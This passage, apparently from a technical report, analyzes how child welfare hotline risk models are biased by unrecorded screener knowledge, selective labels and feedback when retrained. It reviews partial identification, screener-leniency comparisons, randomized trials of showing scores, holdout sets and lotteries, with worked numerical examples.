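Suppose 1,000 past families have identical records. For 400 of them, the screener heard something alarming on the call but did not write it down. These 400 families have a baseline risk of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other 600. The agency screened in 90% of the 400 and 20% of the 600.

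| | Warning sign | No warning sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Screened in | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Screened out | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| New reports among screened-out families | 28 | 96 | 124 |
| New reports if the agency had screened out everyone | 280 | 120 | 400 |

A counterfactual model trained on the 520 screened-out families estimates a baseline risk of 0.24 (124 of 520). The true average is 0.40 across all 1,000 families and 0.575 among the 480 the agency investigated, which is more than twice the model's estimate. The two-stage method described earlier cannot correct this because it needs the content of the call in the training data.

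The general formula for this error is:

**E[Y | X, T = 0] − E[Y0 | X] = −pi(X) × (E[Y0 | X, T = 1] − E[Y0 | X, T = 0])**

In the example, it gives −0.48 × (0.575 − 0.238) = −0.16, whether or not investigations help.

The correction can make an estimate worse. If investigations halve every family's risk, the screened-in families have a recorded rate of 0.29, and an observational model fitted to all 1,000 families estimates 0.26. That is too low, but closer to 0.40 than the counterfactual model's 0.24. The correction raises a score only if screened-out families had more bad outcomes on record than screened-in families with the same features. In Allegheny County, callers re-reported screened-out children more often than screened-in children, so the correction probably raises scores on average there, though it could still lower them for some kinds of families.

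Schubert and colleagues derive how far a hidden fact can shift the mix of cases. Among screened-in families, the odds of having the warning sign equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the screen-in rates for families with and without the sign. Here that ratio is 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), which raises the share with the sign from 40% to 75%. Among screened-out families, the overall odds are multiplied by the ratio of the screen-out rates, one eighth (0.1 ÷ 0.8), which lowers the share to about 8%.

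A shift this large can put families in the wrong order. If another kind of family has a baseline risk of 0.30 and no hidden signs, the counterfactual model estimates its risk correctly and ranks it above the families whose baseline risk is 0.40.

In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, doctors chose whom to test based partly on a sign missing from the model's inputs. When they relied on it fully, a model that was perfect for tested patients had an AUC of 0.38 among untested patients, which is worse than chance (0.5). Weighting the tested patients by the model's inputs did not prevent this reversal, but weighting that also used the missing sign did. A child welfare agency cannot calculate those weights if nobody recorded the sign.

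### Reporting a range instead of a single estimate

An analyst who cannot rule out unrecorded facts can still calculate the lowest and highest baseline risks that fit the records, which economists call partial identification. In the example, the only unknown is how many of the 480 screened-in families would have had a new report if left alone. The total is 124 in 1,000 if none would have and 604 if all would have, so the baseline risk is between 12% and 60%. This range is 48 percentage points wide, the same as the screen-in rate.

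Further assumptions narrow the range. The table continues to suppose that investigations halved the risk.

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None about how screeners chose | 12% | 60% |
| Screened-in families were in at least as much danger as screened-out ones | 24% | 60% |
| Investigations did not raise the average rate of new reports | 26% | 60% |
| Screened-in families' baseline risk was one to two times that of screened-out ones | 24% | 35% |
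| Screened-in families' baseline risk was one to three times that of screened-out ones | 24% | 47% |

The counterfactual model's estimate gives a lower limit of 24%, and the observational model's gives 26%. If the assumptions behind both limits hold, an analyst can treat the higher estimate as a minimum. However, the assumption about new reports is doubtful, because an investigation can lead people to watch a family more closely and report it more often.

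The last two rows are a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate changes as the analyst assumes stronger unrecorded facts. The true ratio in the example is 2.4, so the range based on a maximum ratio of 2 does not include the true risk of 40%. An analyst cannot determine the right maximum from the records. They could use how much the strongest recorded facts change the risk as a guide, but what a screener hears on the phone may matter more than any of those facts.

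Ranges can also be too wide to rank families. Suppose screeners screen in 10% of another kind of family, and 30% of those screened out have a new report. If the analyst assumes nothing about how screeners chose, the baseline risk for this kind of family is between 27% and 37%. That range lies within the 12% to 60% range of the first kind, so the analyst cannot tell the screener which kind is at higher risk.

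Ranges are more useful for comparing two models than for judging one, because the difference in error rates depends only on the families that one model flags and the other does not. If the agency screened out most of those families, the missing outcomes have little effect on the comparison, even if neither model's own error rate is clear.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply partial identification to accuracy and fairness together. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each of two groups, and fairness by how similar the groups' flag rates are. They derive a test of whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available, without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. If it could not be, they construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair,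 whatever the missing outcomes were. They have not yet published an application to real data.

They credit Rambachan and colleagues with a more general framework that bounds a model's performance under various assumptions about hidden confounding. The framework would suit an agency that wants to test a hotline model without relying entirely on the doubly robust method.

### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

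Differences between screeners can narrow the range without assuming how strong the hidden facts are. Suppose calls about the families in the example reach screeners at random, so each screener handles the same mix. One lenient screener investigates 50% of families with the warning sign and 5% of families without it. The most lenient screener investigates only 10% of families with the sign and none of the families without it.

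| Per 1,000 families | Screened out | New reports among them | Rate | Range for baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency average | 520 | 124 | 24% | 12% to 60% |
| Lenient screener | 770 | 254 | 33% | 25% to 48% |
| Most lenient screener | 960 | 372 | 39% | 37% to 41% |

All three ranges describe the same families, so the analyst can use the narrowest. The most lenient screener left almost all of them untreated, so the analyst has few outcomes to guess.

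De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017 to use disagreement between decision-makers to test algorithms when outcomes are missing and people know things that the data omit. Gross and Baron's study of foster care in Michigan used similar differences between child protection investigators.

The method requires near-random assignment of cases to screeners, which is less plausible at a hotline. Allegheny's call workers handle different kinds of calls depending on their shifts, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. An analyst could compare screeners within the same shift, but would then have fewer cases per screener. With hundreds of data items, few families have similar records, so the method is better suited to checking a model's average error than to scoring an individual family.

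The choice of screener must also affect the family only through the decision to investigate. Kiani, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding*, doubt that this holds for child placement, because places that are slower to remove children may offer other programs that make staying at home safer. Similarly, a lenient hotline screener might refer more families to a community program.

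Kiani and colleagues propose a different way to use inconsistent decisions. Agencies often record more about children they remove than about those they leave at home. Some removed children return home within 30 days, and the researchers assume that such a quick return usually means the removal was a mistake. These children have both a full record and an outcome at home. Analysts can use their records to model the risk at home, apply the model to other removed children, and then fit a final model that needs only the facts recorded for every child.

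If caseworkers relied on facts missing even from the fuller records when they chose which children to send home, those children were probably safer than others who looked the same on paper, and the estimate is again too low. A short removal may also harm a child, and Kiani and colleagues suggest using differences between locations to adjust for the removal's effect. Their method would not help with a fact that only the screener heard, because it needs a group of families for whom someone recorded that fact.

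### A randomized trial of showing the score

If an agency chose by lottery which families to investigate, unrecorded facts would not bias the correction. Researchers have instead randomized whether staff could see a risk score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one such trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the current allegation. A lottery decided whether the team could see a household's scores, and the result still applied if someone reported the household again. The trial covered 4,681 children. When the scores were available, the teams wrote them in their notes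 at least 73% of the time.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into a "harm index", counting visits starting 30 days after the first report in the trial.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
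| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method for combining them or the test of the worst 1%. Visits of all six kinds fell, though none of the decreases was significant at the usual 5% level. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool reduced harm, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

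The benefit came from teams choosing different children to investigate, not from more investigations. The county investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and the rate for high-scoring children did not change noticeably. With the tool, the children that teams screened out had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of screened-in children, compared with 6% without it. Among screened-out children with the top score of 20, average harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above it when they had it.

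Grimon and Mills think that, with the score, the teams didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on the current allegation. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody, and the difference between past and current events somewhat more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams considered whether another investigation would help, because many high-scoring families had just had one. In that case, the teams were partly choosing families by expected benefit, although the tool did not predict that benefit.

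Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool screened in Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### What the trial says about baseline risk

The trial did not randomize investigations, so the screened-out children in both groups were still those a team had chosen not to investigate. A counterfactual model fitted to those children could underestimate risk for the reasons already given. The two groups have the same average baseline risk, so an analyst could compare them as if they were two screeners. But the teams screened in about 30% of children in each group, so the comparison narrows the range only if the two groups' ranges happen to differ.

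The trial provides more evidence about the children for whom the tool changed the decision. The number of investigations stayed the same, so the tool moved about as many children out of the investigated group as into it. The harm index fell by 0.06 standard deviations among screened-out children, who made up 70% of the total, which averages to 0.042 across all children. If the tool moved one child in ten in each direction, those it moved in would have had a baseline harm index 0.42 standard deviations higher, on average, than those it moved out. If it moved one in twenty, the difference would be 0.84. This calculation holds even if the records omit some of what the teams knew, because the lottery made the trial's two groups alike in both recorded and unrecorded facts.

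However, the later harm of a screened-out child is not purely a baseline outcome, because a later report could still lead to an investigation. Children in the trial had an average of 2.2 reports, so a team could screen out the first and investigate the next, with or without the tool each time. Grimon and Mills found similar but less precise results for children whom no team investigated during the trial.

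The trial also provides indirect evidence that investigations protect children. Total harm fell while the number of investigations stayed the same. If the tool only changed which families were investigated, the children it added must have gained more than the children it removed lost. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the tool changed how investigators behaved.

Re-referral fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from education staff rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that counts of new reports may be a poor measure of children's welfare.

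Grimon and Mills used bounds to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. The missing outcomes include how children with lower scores whom the teams investigated would have fared without an investigation. The researchers assumed that investigation had no effect on these children. Even with this assumption, which favors the tool, the tool alone did slightly worse than the teams that used it, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. The difference was not statistically clear. For comparison, harm was about half a standard deviation higher among children who entered foster care than among other children.

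### A score shown only in the morning

A technical fault can sometimes substitute for random assignment. In a large county in the western United States, the case management system could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared how decisions changed in the two sessions after the county introduced the tool. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person on one report.

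With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the reports they accepted to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were modest and faded over time, and decisions on higher-risk reports did not change. The comparison depends on the assumption that morning and afternoon reports would have followed the same trend without the tool, which is a stronger assumption than random assignment requires.

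The change in decisions created some new comparison cases. If the morning teams left alone some low-risk families they would previously have investigated, those families' later outcomes help show their baseline risk. The study provides no such evidence about high-risk families, for whom an underestimate would do the most harm.

### Families whom the agency never leaves alone

Teams cannot produce comparison cases for some reports because the response isn't up to them. In the county with the morning scores, a hotline supervisor sends urgent reports, such as one about an infant locked in a car, straight to a caseworker or the police. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency.

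If an agency screens in every family of a certain kind, a counterfactual model has no screened-out families of that kind to learn from and has to extrapolate from others. If it relies mainly on family history, it may give a very low score to a child with no history and a clear allegation of abuse. Without further assumptions, the baseline risk of such families could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Leaving them out of the model, as Coston and colleagues suggest, is sensible if the agency can identify them reliably before anyone relies on a score. Otherwise, the agency needs another source of information. Using a model can also create more of these gaps by making staff decide more uniformly.

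A model that predicts placement has the opposite gap, because it lacks outcomes for families whom the agency almost never investigates. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the screeners' agreement to fill it:

1. Fit a model that predicts whether screeners will screen in a report. Every report has a recorded decision, so no labels are missing.
2. Find the screened-out reports to which this model gives less than a 5% chance of being screened in.
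3. Add them to the training data as cases without a placement.
4. Weight the investigated cases to correct for any remaining selection, then fit the risk model.

The method assumes that screeners are right when they consistently make the same decision about a kind of family, but not that they are reliable in general.

On Allegheny's records, the extra labels hardly changed the model's overall accuracy because few reports met the 5% threshold. The researchers then altered the data so that only reports with a predicted screen-in chance above 90% counted as investigated, and no other family had a placement. A model trained only on the investigated cases did not generalize to families whom screeners would confidently have screened out. Adding the extra labels to the training data corrected this, but the researchers could see the problem only when they tested the model on data that included those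 labels.

### Using agreement in both directions

The 2021 version by De-Arteaga and colleagues can also use agreement to screen in. If D is the screener's decision and A is the set of reports on which screeners seem to agree, the new label is:

**Label = D for reports in A, and the recorded outcome Y for all others**

This could correct part of the treatment error. Suppose screeners would almost always investigate a certain kind of family, and in-home services then keep the child out of care. The recorded placement outcome is 0, but the new label is 1, so the model learns to give such families a high score. But the score no longer estimates baseline risk, because a decision to investigate does not mean that harm would certainly have followed without an investigation.

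Only one screener decides on each report, so the researchers had to infer whether screeners would agree. They first looked for reports on which a model could predict the decision with at least 95% confidence. They then calculated how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. They did not treat a prediction as agreement if it depended heavily on one or a few screeners.

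The method was tested on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, using the quarter of investigated cases with the highest scores. A model trained only on placement gave too little priority to cases in which an investigator confirmed the allegation or the agency offered services. A model trained only on screening decisions found more of those cases but fewer placements. The model trained on combined labels also found considerably more of those cases than the placement model did, with about the same precision for placement.

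However, staff at the same agency decide whether to confirm an allegation or offer services, so they may share the screeners' mistaken views. The test also covers only investigated cases, so it cannot show whether the method works for families nobody investigated.

The method also does not solve the problem of the warning sign heard on the call. The agency screened in 48% of the families in that example, so a model could not confidently predict its decisions from the records, and the method would keep the families' recorded outcomes.

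### When all the experts are wrong in the same way

De-Arteaga and colleagues used simulated triage decisions to test how much bias the method could tolerate. They took vital signs from real emergency patients and simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. One model learned only from hospitalization, an incomplete measure of need. The table gives each model's AUC for true need, which the researchers knew because they had simulated it.

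| Simulated experts | Recorded outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All often miss one kind of patient | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The combined labels worked even when the experts made many mistakes, as long as the mistakes did not look like complete agreement. When every expert turned away every woman, the method treated the bias as expertise and performed far worse than the model that did not use the experts' decisions.

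The researchers suggest looking for a shared bias by checking how much the new labels change the percentage of each group that a model flags. The change was by far the largest in the simulation where the method failed, but a large change could also mean that the labels had corrected an earlier bias. In Allegheny, calls involving at least one Black child made up 48.8% of the highest-scoring quarter with the placement model and 50.0% with the combined labels. This small difference is mildly reassuring about race, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both models share, including one against poor families.

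### Asking experts what would have happened

An alternative is to ask experts about the missing outcome directly, instead of inferring their views from past decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach in 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal problem, such as organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

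The researchers trained neural networks on the known outcomes of the other 1,068 patients and, to varying degrees, on the experts' estimates.

| Weight on the experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

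The three models had almost the same AUC, although their predictions were very different. The model that ignored the experts learned from a group in which 68% of patients recovered. It gave patients with unknown outcomes relatively high chances of recovery, which differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. The model that followed the experts most closely had a larger error on the known outcomes than the 0.25 it would have had by giving every patient a 50% chance. The two models that used the experts' estimates also gave extra weight to known poor outcomes, so the estimates alone do not explain the differences between the models.

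Nobody can check which model was more accurate for the 1,429 patients. The experts may have been right that most had little chance, but they may also have shared the pessimism that led the treating doctors to withdraw life support. There are few patients whose recovery could have proved them wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as informed opinion and recommend reporting results for the two groups separately.

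A child welfare agency could ask experienced screeners to read the kinds of reports it always investigates and estimate what would have happened if nobody had visited. Their estimates would at least address baseline risk, whereas a past decision to investigate may simply reflect a legal requirement. But the screeners would have little experience to base these estimates on, because they would have seen very few such families go without an investigation.

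## What happens when a deployed model is retrained

An agency that uses a risk model will eventually want to retrain it, because families, policies and data systems change. By then the old scores will have influenced which families the agency investigated, and therefore which outcomes it recorded.

### A ranking that keeps reversing

In the earlier example, type A families have a baseline risk of 0.60, which falls to 0.20 if the agency investigates, and type B families have a baseline risk of 0.30, which falls to 0.25. The first observational model wrongly ranks type B higher. Suppose workers follow the scores completely, investigating every family of the higher-ranked type and no others. Each year, the agency retrains the model only on that year's records.

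| Model | Rates in its training records (A, B) | Type it ranks higher | Rates in the new records (A, B) | Average rate of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24, 0.295 | B | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Second | 0.60, 0.25 | A | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.20, 0.30 | B | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.425 |

The second model is right only because the first model's mistake left every type A family untreated for a year. Once the second model leads the agency to treat those families, the treatment hides their risk again. Over many years the average rate is 0.3375, the same as if the agency tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each family. The staff had achieved 0.2675 without a model.

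Training on all past records slows the reversals but does not end them. If the records from before the model count as one year, the model ranks type A first for three years. By then, successful investigations have lowered type A's pooled rate to 0.288, just below type B's 0.289, so the order reverses.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When higher scores lead to more intervention and intervention lowers risk, repeatedly retraining a model on the newest data can make its scores alternate indefinitely between two values or settle at a value that already includes the effect of the interventions they prompt.

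The outcome depends on how strongly workers respond to the score. Suppose they investigate a type A family with a probability equal to its score, so the next recorded rate is 0.60 − 0.40 × score. Starting from 0.24, successive models give scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.44, which eventually settle at about 0.43. The model would then match its records perfectly but underestimate type A's baseline risk by 17 points. If each 10-point increase in the score instead raised the chance of an investigation by more than 25 points, the scores would not settle, because each change would cause a larger one in the opposite direction.

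The proof assumes that each round involves new people and that the effects of earlier interventions have worn off. Hotlines often receive repeated reports about the same families, so a real agency's scores would probably change in a less regular pattern.

### How a counterfactual model loses its comparison cases

A counterfactual model ranks type A higher from the start, which gives the agency the best available result. But if workers follow it completely, they investigate all 1,000 type A families, and the next year's records contain no screened-out type A families. Their propensity is then 1, so the weight 1/(1 − pi) requires dividing by zero. If the analyst retrains on those records alone, the only usable outcomes come from type B, and a simple model would give every family a risk of 0.30.

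A model trained only on screened-in cases has the opposite problem. It estimates type A's risk at 0.20 and type B's at 0.25, so workers investigate only type B. Type A's rate then rises to 0.60, but the training data exclude the records that would show the increase.

Allegheny County's high-risk protocol makes comparison cases scarcer. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that under Version 2 of the tool, it applied to the 24% of referrals that had a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger. The default was to screen them in, and a supervisor had to justify any override in writing. The low-risk protocol covered another 4%, and screeners had full discretion over the remaining 72%.

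If supervisors overrode such a default for 5% of type A families, 1,000 families would provide 50 comparison cases, and the estimate of baseline risk would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Those 50 families would also be unrepresentative, because supervisors presumably override the default for families who seem safer than their scores suggest. Unless the analyst can account for the supervisors' reasons, this hidden confounding makes the estimate too low.

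Version 2 was free of feedback from Version 1 because the outcomes in its training data ended on July 31, 2016, before the county introduced Version 1 that August. A version trained on later referrals would not have this protection.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's findings suggest what such a version might learn. Removals within 180 days of a screened-in general protective services referral fell by 2.7 percentage points from the period before any tool to the period with Version 2. Removals also fell by 1.5 points after the more serious reports, for which screeners do not use the tool. A model retrained on the newer records would tend to give lower scores, but the analyst would not know how much of the fall in removals came from better screening, other policies or the pandemic.

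### How closely workers follow the scores

Feedback is weaker when workers often disregard the scores. In the example, suppose the second model ranks type A first, but workers investigate only 70% of type A families and use the remaining places for type B. The recorded rates are 0.32 for type A and 0.285 for type B, so the retrained model keeps the right order.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the chance of a screen-in in Allegheny rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because of families under the high-risk protocol. If those families made up 24% of cases, their screen-in rate rose by roughly 8 points, though the tool may not be the only cause.

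*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Cheng's study of call screeners in Allegheny, found that senior screeners screened in more referrals than junior and temporary staff when the scores and case characteristics were the same. Less experienced workers also made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did senior workers who had screened referrals before the tool existed. Feedback could therefore become stronger as those senior workers leave.

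Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, made much less use of a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which they were supposed to check only after an initial discussion. The researchers found just two reports for which a high score changed the decision.

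Workers paid most attention to very high and very low scores and treated those in the middle as uninformative. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool relied too much on family history. They screened out one child with a score of 19 because the problems in the record were old and the agency had already investigated them.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions. However, the sample was small, and their estimate is compatible with the odds of a screen-in being nearly 1.8 times as high when the score is 10 points higher. The county had only recently introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

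Comparing Douglas County with Allegheny suggests that feedback depends heavily on the policy attached to a score. Douglas County required no particular action in response to a score, whereas Allegheny's high-risk protocol changes the default when a score reaches 18.

### Why a fall in accuracy can mean success or failure

In a 2019 medical paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the better a model and its interventions are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. Retraining may not be the best response, since the model may seem inaccurate only because people acted on its predictions.

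The type A and type B models show how hard this is to detect. After a year in use, the first model's AUC falls from 0.54 on its training records to 0.32, and the second's falls from 0.68 to 0.43. An agency that withdrew any model with an AUC below 0.5 would withdraw both, although the first has the worst ranking of the two types and the second has the best.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a change in AUC reveals harm. In their simplified setting, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and now treat only one of two groups. If they choose the high-risk group and treatment always helps, the AUC must fall. This means the model did good if they previously treated no one, because high-risk patients gained treatment. It means the model did harm if they previously treated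 everyone, because low-risk patients lost it. A hotline has always investigated some families and not others, so neither rule applies directly.

Good calibration after deployment does not show that a model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either it did not change who received treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. The theorem applies to calibration against recorded outcomes. A model of baseline risk can stay calibrated to Y0, the outcome without treatment, while it improves decisions, but the agency then needs comparison cases to check that calibration.

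A harmful model can also appear to succeed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors therefore deny them a machine that oxygenates the blood, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts a survival chance of zero. A hotline model that predicted placement from all reports could also help make its own predictions come true, because a high score leads to an investigation and placement normally requires one.

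### Keeping old records and recording more about each decision

The simplest protection is to keep the records from before deployment. In the example, they contain 100 screened-out type A families for a counterfactual model to learn from. An analyst can add screened-out cases from later years for the family types that still have them.

But old records become less relevant over time. Liley and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether an older model has become inaccurate because the world changed or because people intervened. Data definitions change too. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped public benefits records and most behavioral health items from Version 2 because they no longer matched the data behind Version 1, which the county had introduced only two years earlier.

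The agency should also record the score, whether the worker saw it, what the worker would have decided without it, and the reason for the final decision. Teams in Douglas County discuss a report before they look at the score, which would make this easy. In four of the screen-outs there, workers noted that the family already had a social worker or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counselor. A model that included such facts would be less likely to mistake the effect of existing help for low baseline risk.

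In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) doubt that records of decisions are enough, because it is hard to know how much a score influenced each decision. This concern is less serious for a hotline, which records every screening decision. If there is no hidden confounding, an analyst can estimate baseline risk without knowing why a worker screened out a family.

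### Withholding the score from some cases

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a "holdout set", a random group of people who get no risk score. Doctors treat them as they would without the model, and analysts retrain the model on the group's outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from prediction errors and missing scores then grows more slowly than the population, so the harm per person shrinks. It does not shrink if the agency either never updates the model or retrains it on people who had scores.

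This remedy removes the score's influence but not the influence of the agency's staff. If workers in the example returned to their old habits for the held-out families, an observational model would again rank the two types in the wrong order. A counterfactual model would benefit because workers would again screen out 10% of type A families, providing new comparison cases.

However, workers might not return to their old habits. In Douglas County, they sometimes guessed the score before looking at it, though one worker guessed 8 when the score was 15. Newer staff may never have screened without a tool. Withholding the score from whole teams, as Douglas County did, would reduce the scores' influence but not eliminate it.

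Whether a holdout set is ethical depends on what could happen to people without a score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare two medical models in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They think a holdout set could be acceptable for a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, because the harm is not immediate and doctors have other information. They consider it a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients consent, for a model that warns of sepsis, which can kill quickly.

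Among hotline reports, long-standing, less serious neglect is closer to the first case, and a recent injury to a baby is closer to the second. But withholding a score is much less drastic than withholding an investigation, because workers can still investigate any family that worries them. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills withheld scores in this way.

### Leaving some families uninvestigated by lottery

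Deciding close calls by lottery would provide comparison cases free of hidden confounding, which could be used to retrain a model as well as test it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services notes that Pennsylvania law lets the county dismiss general protective services referrals at its discretion. That may leave room for a lottery, though the county's discretion may not extend to dismissing referrals at random.

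A lottery is most acceptable for the families the agency least needs to learn about. Leaving 50 random type B families uninvestigated would cause two or three additional bad outcomes. Leaving 50 type A families uninvestigated would cause 20, and the agency would have good reason to expect them. A more accurate model would not justify that harm, and the agency would learn little about type A from a lottery limited to close calls.

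The agency could instead decide to always investigate type A families and stop estimating their risk. But it would still have to recognize them, and the high-risk protocol identifies them by their scores. A new model trained without comparison cases for these families might give them low scores, which would remove them from the protocol. So the agency would need to keep using the old model to identify these families, or keep the old screened-out records in the new model's training data.
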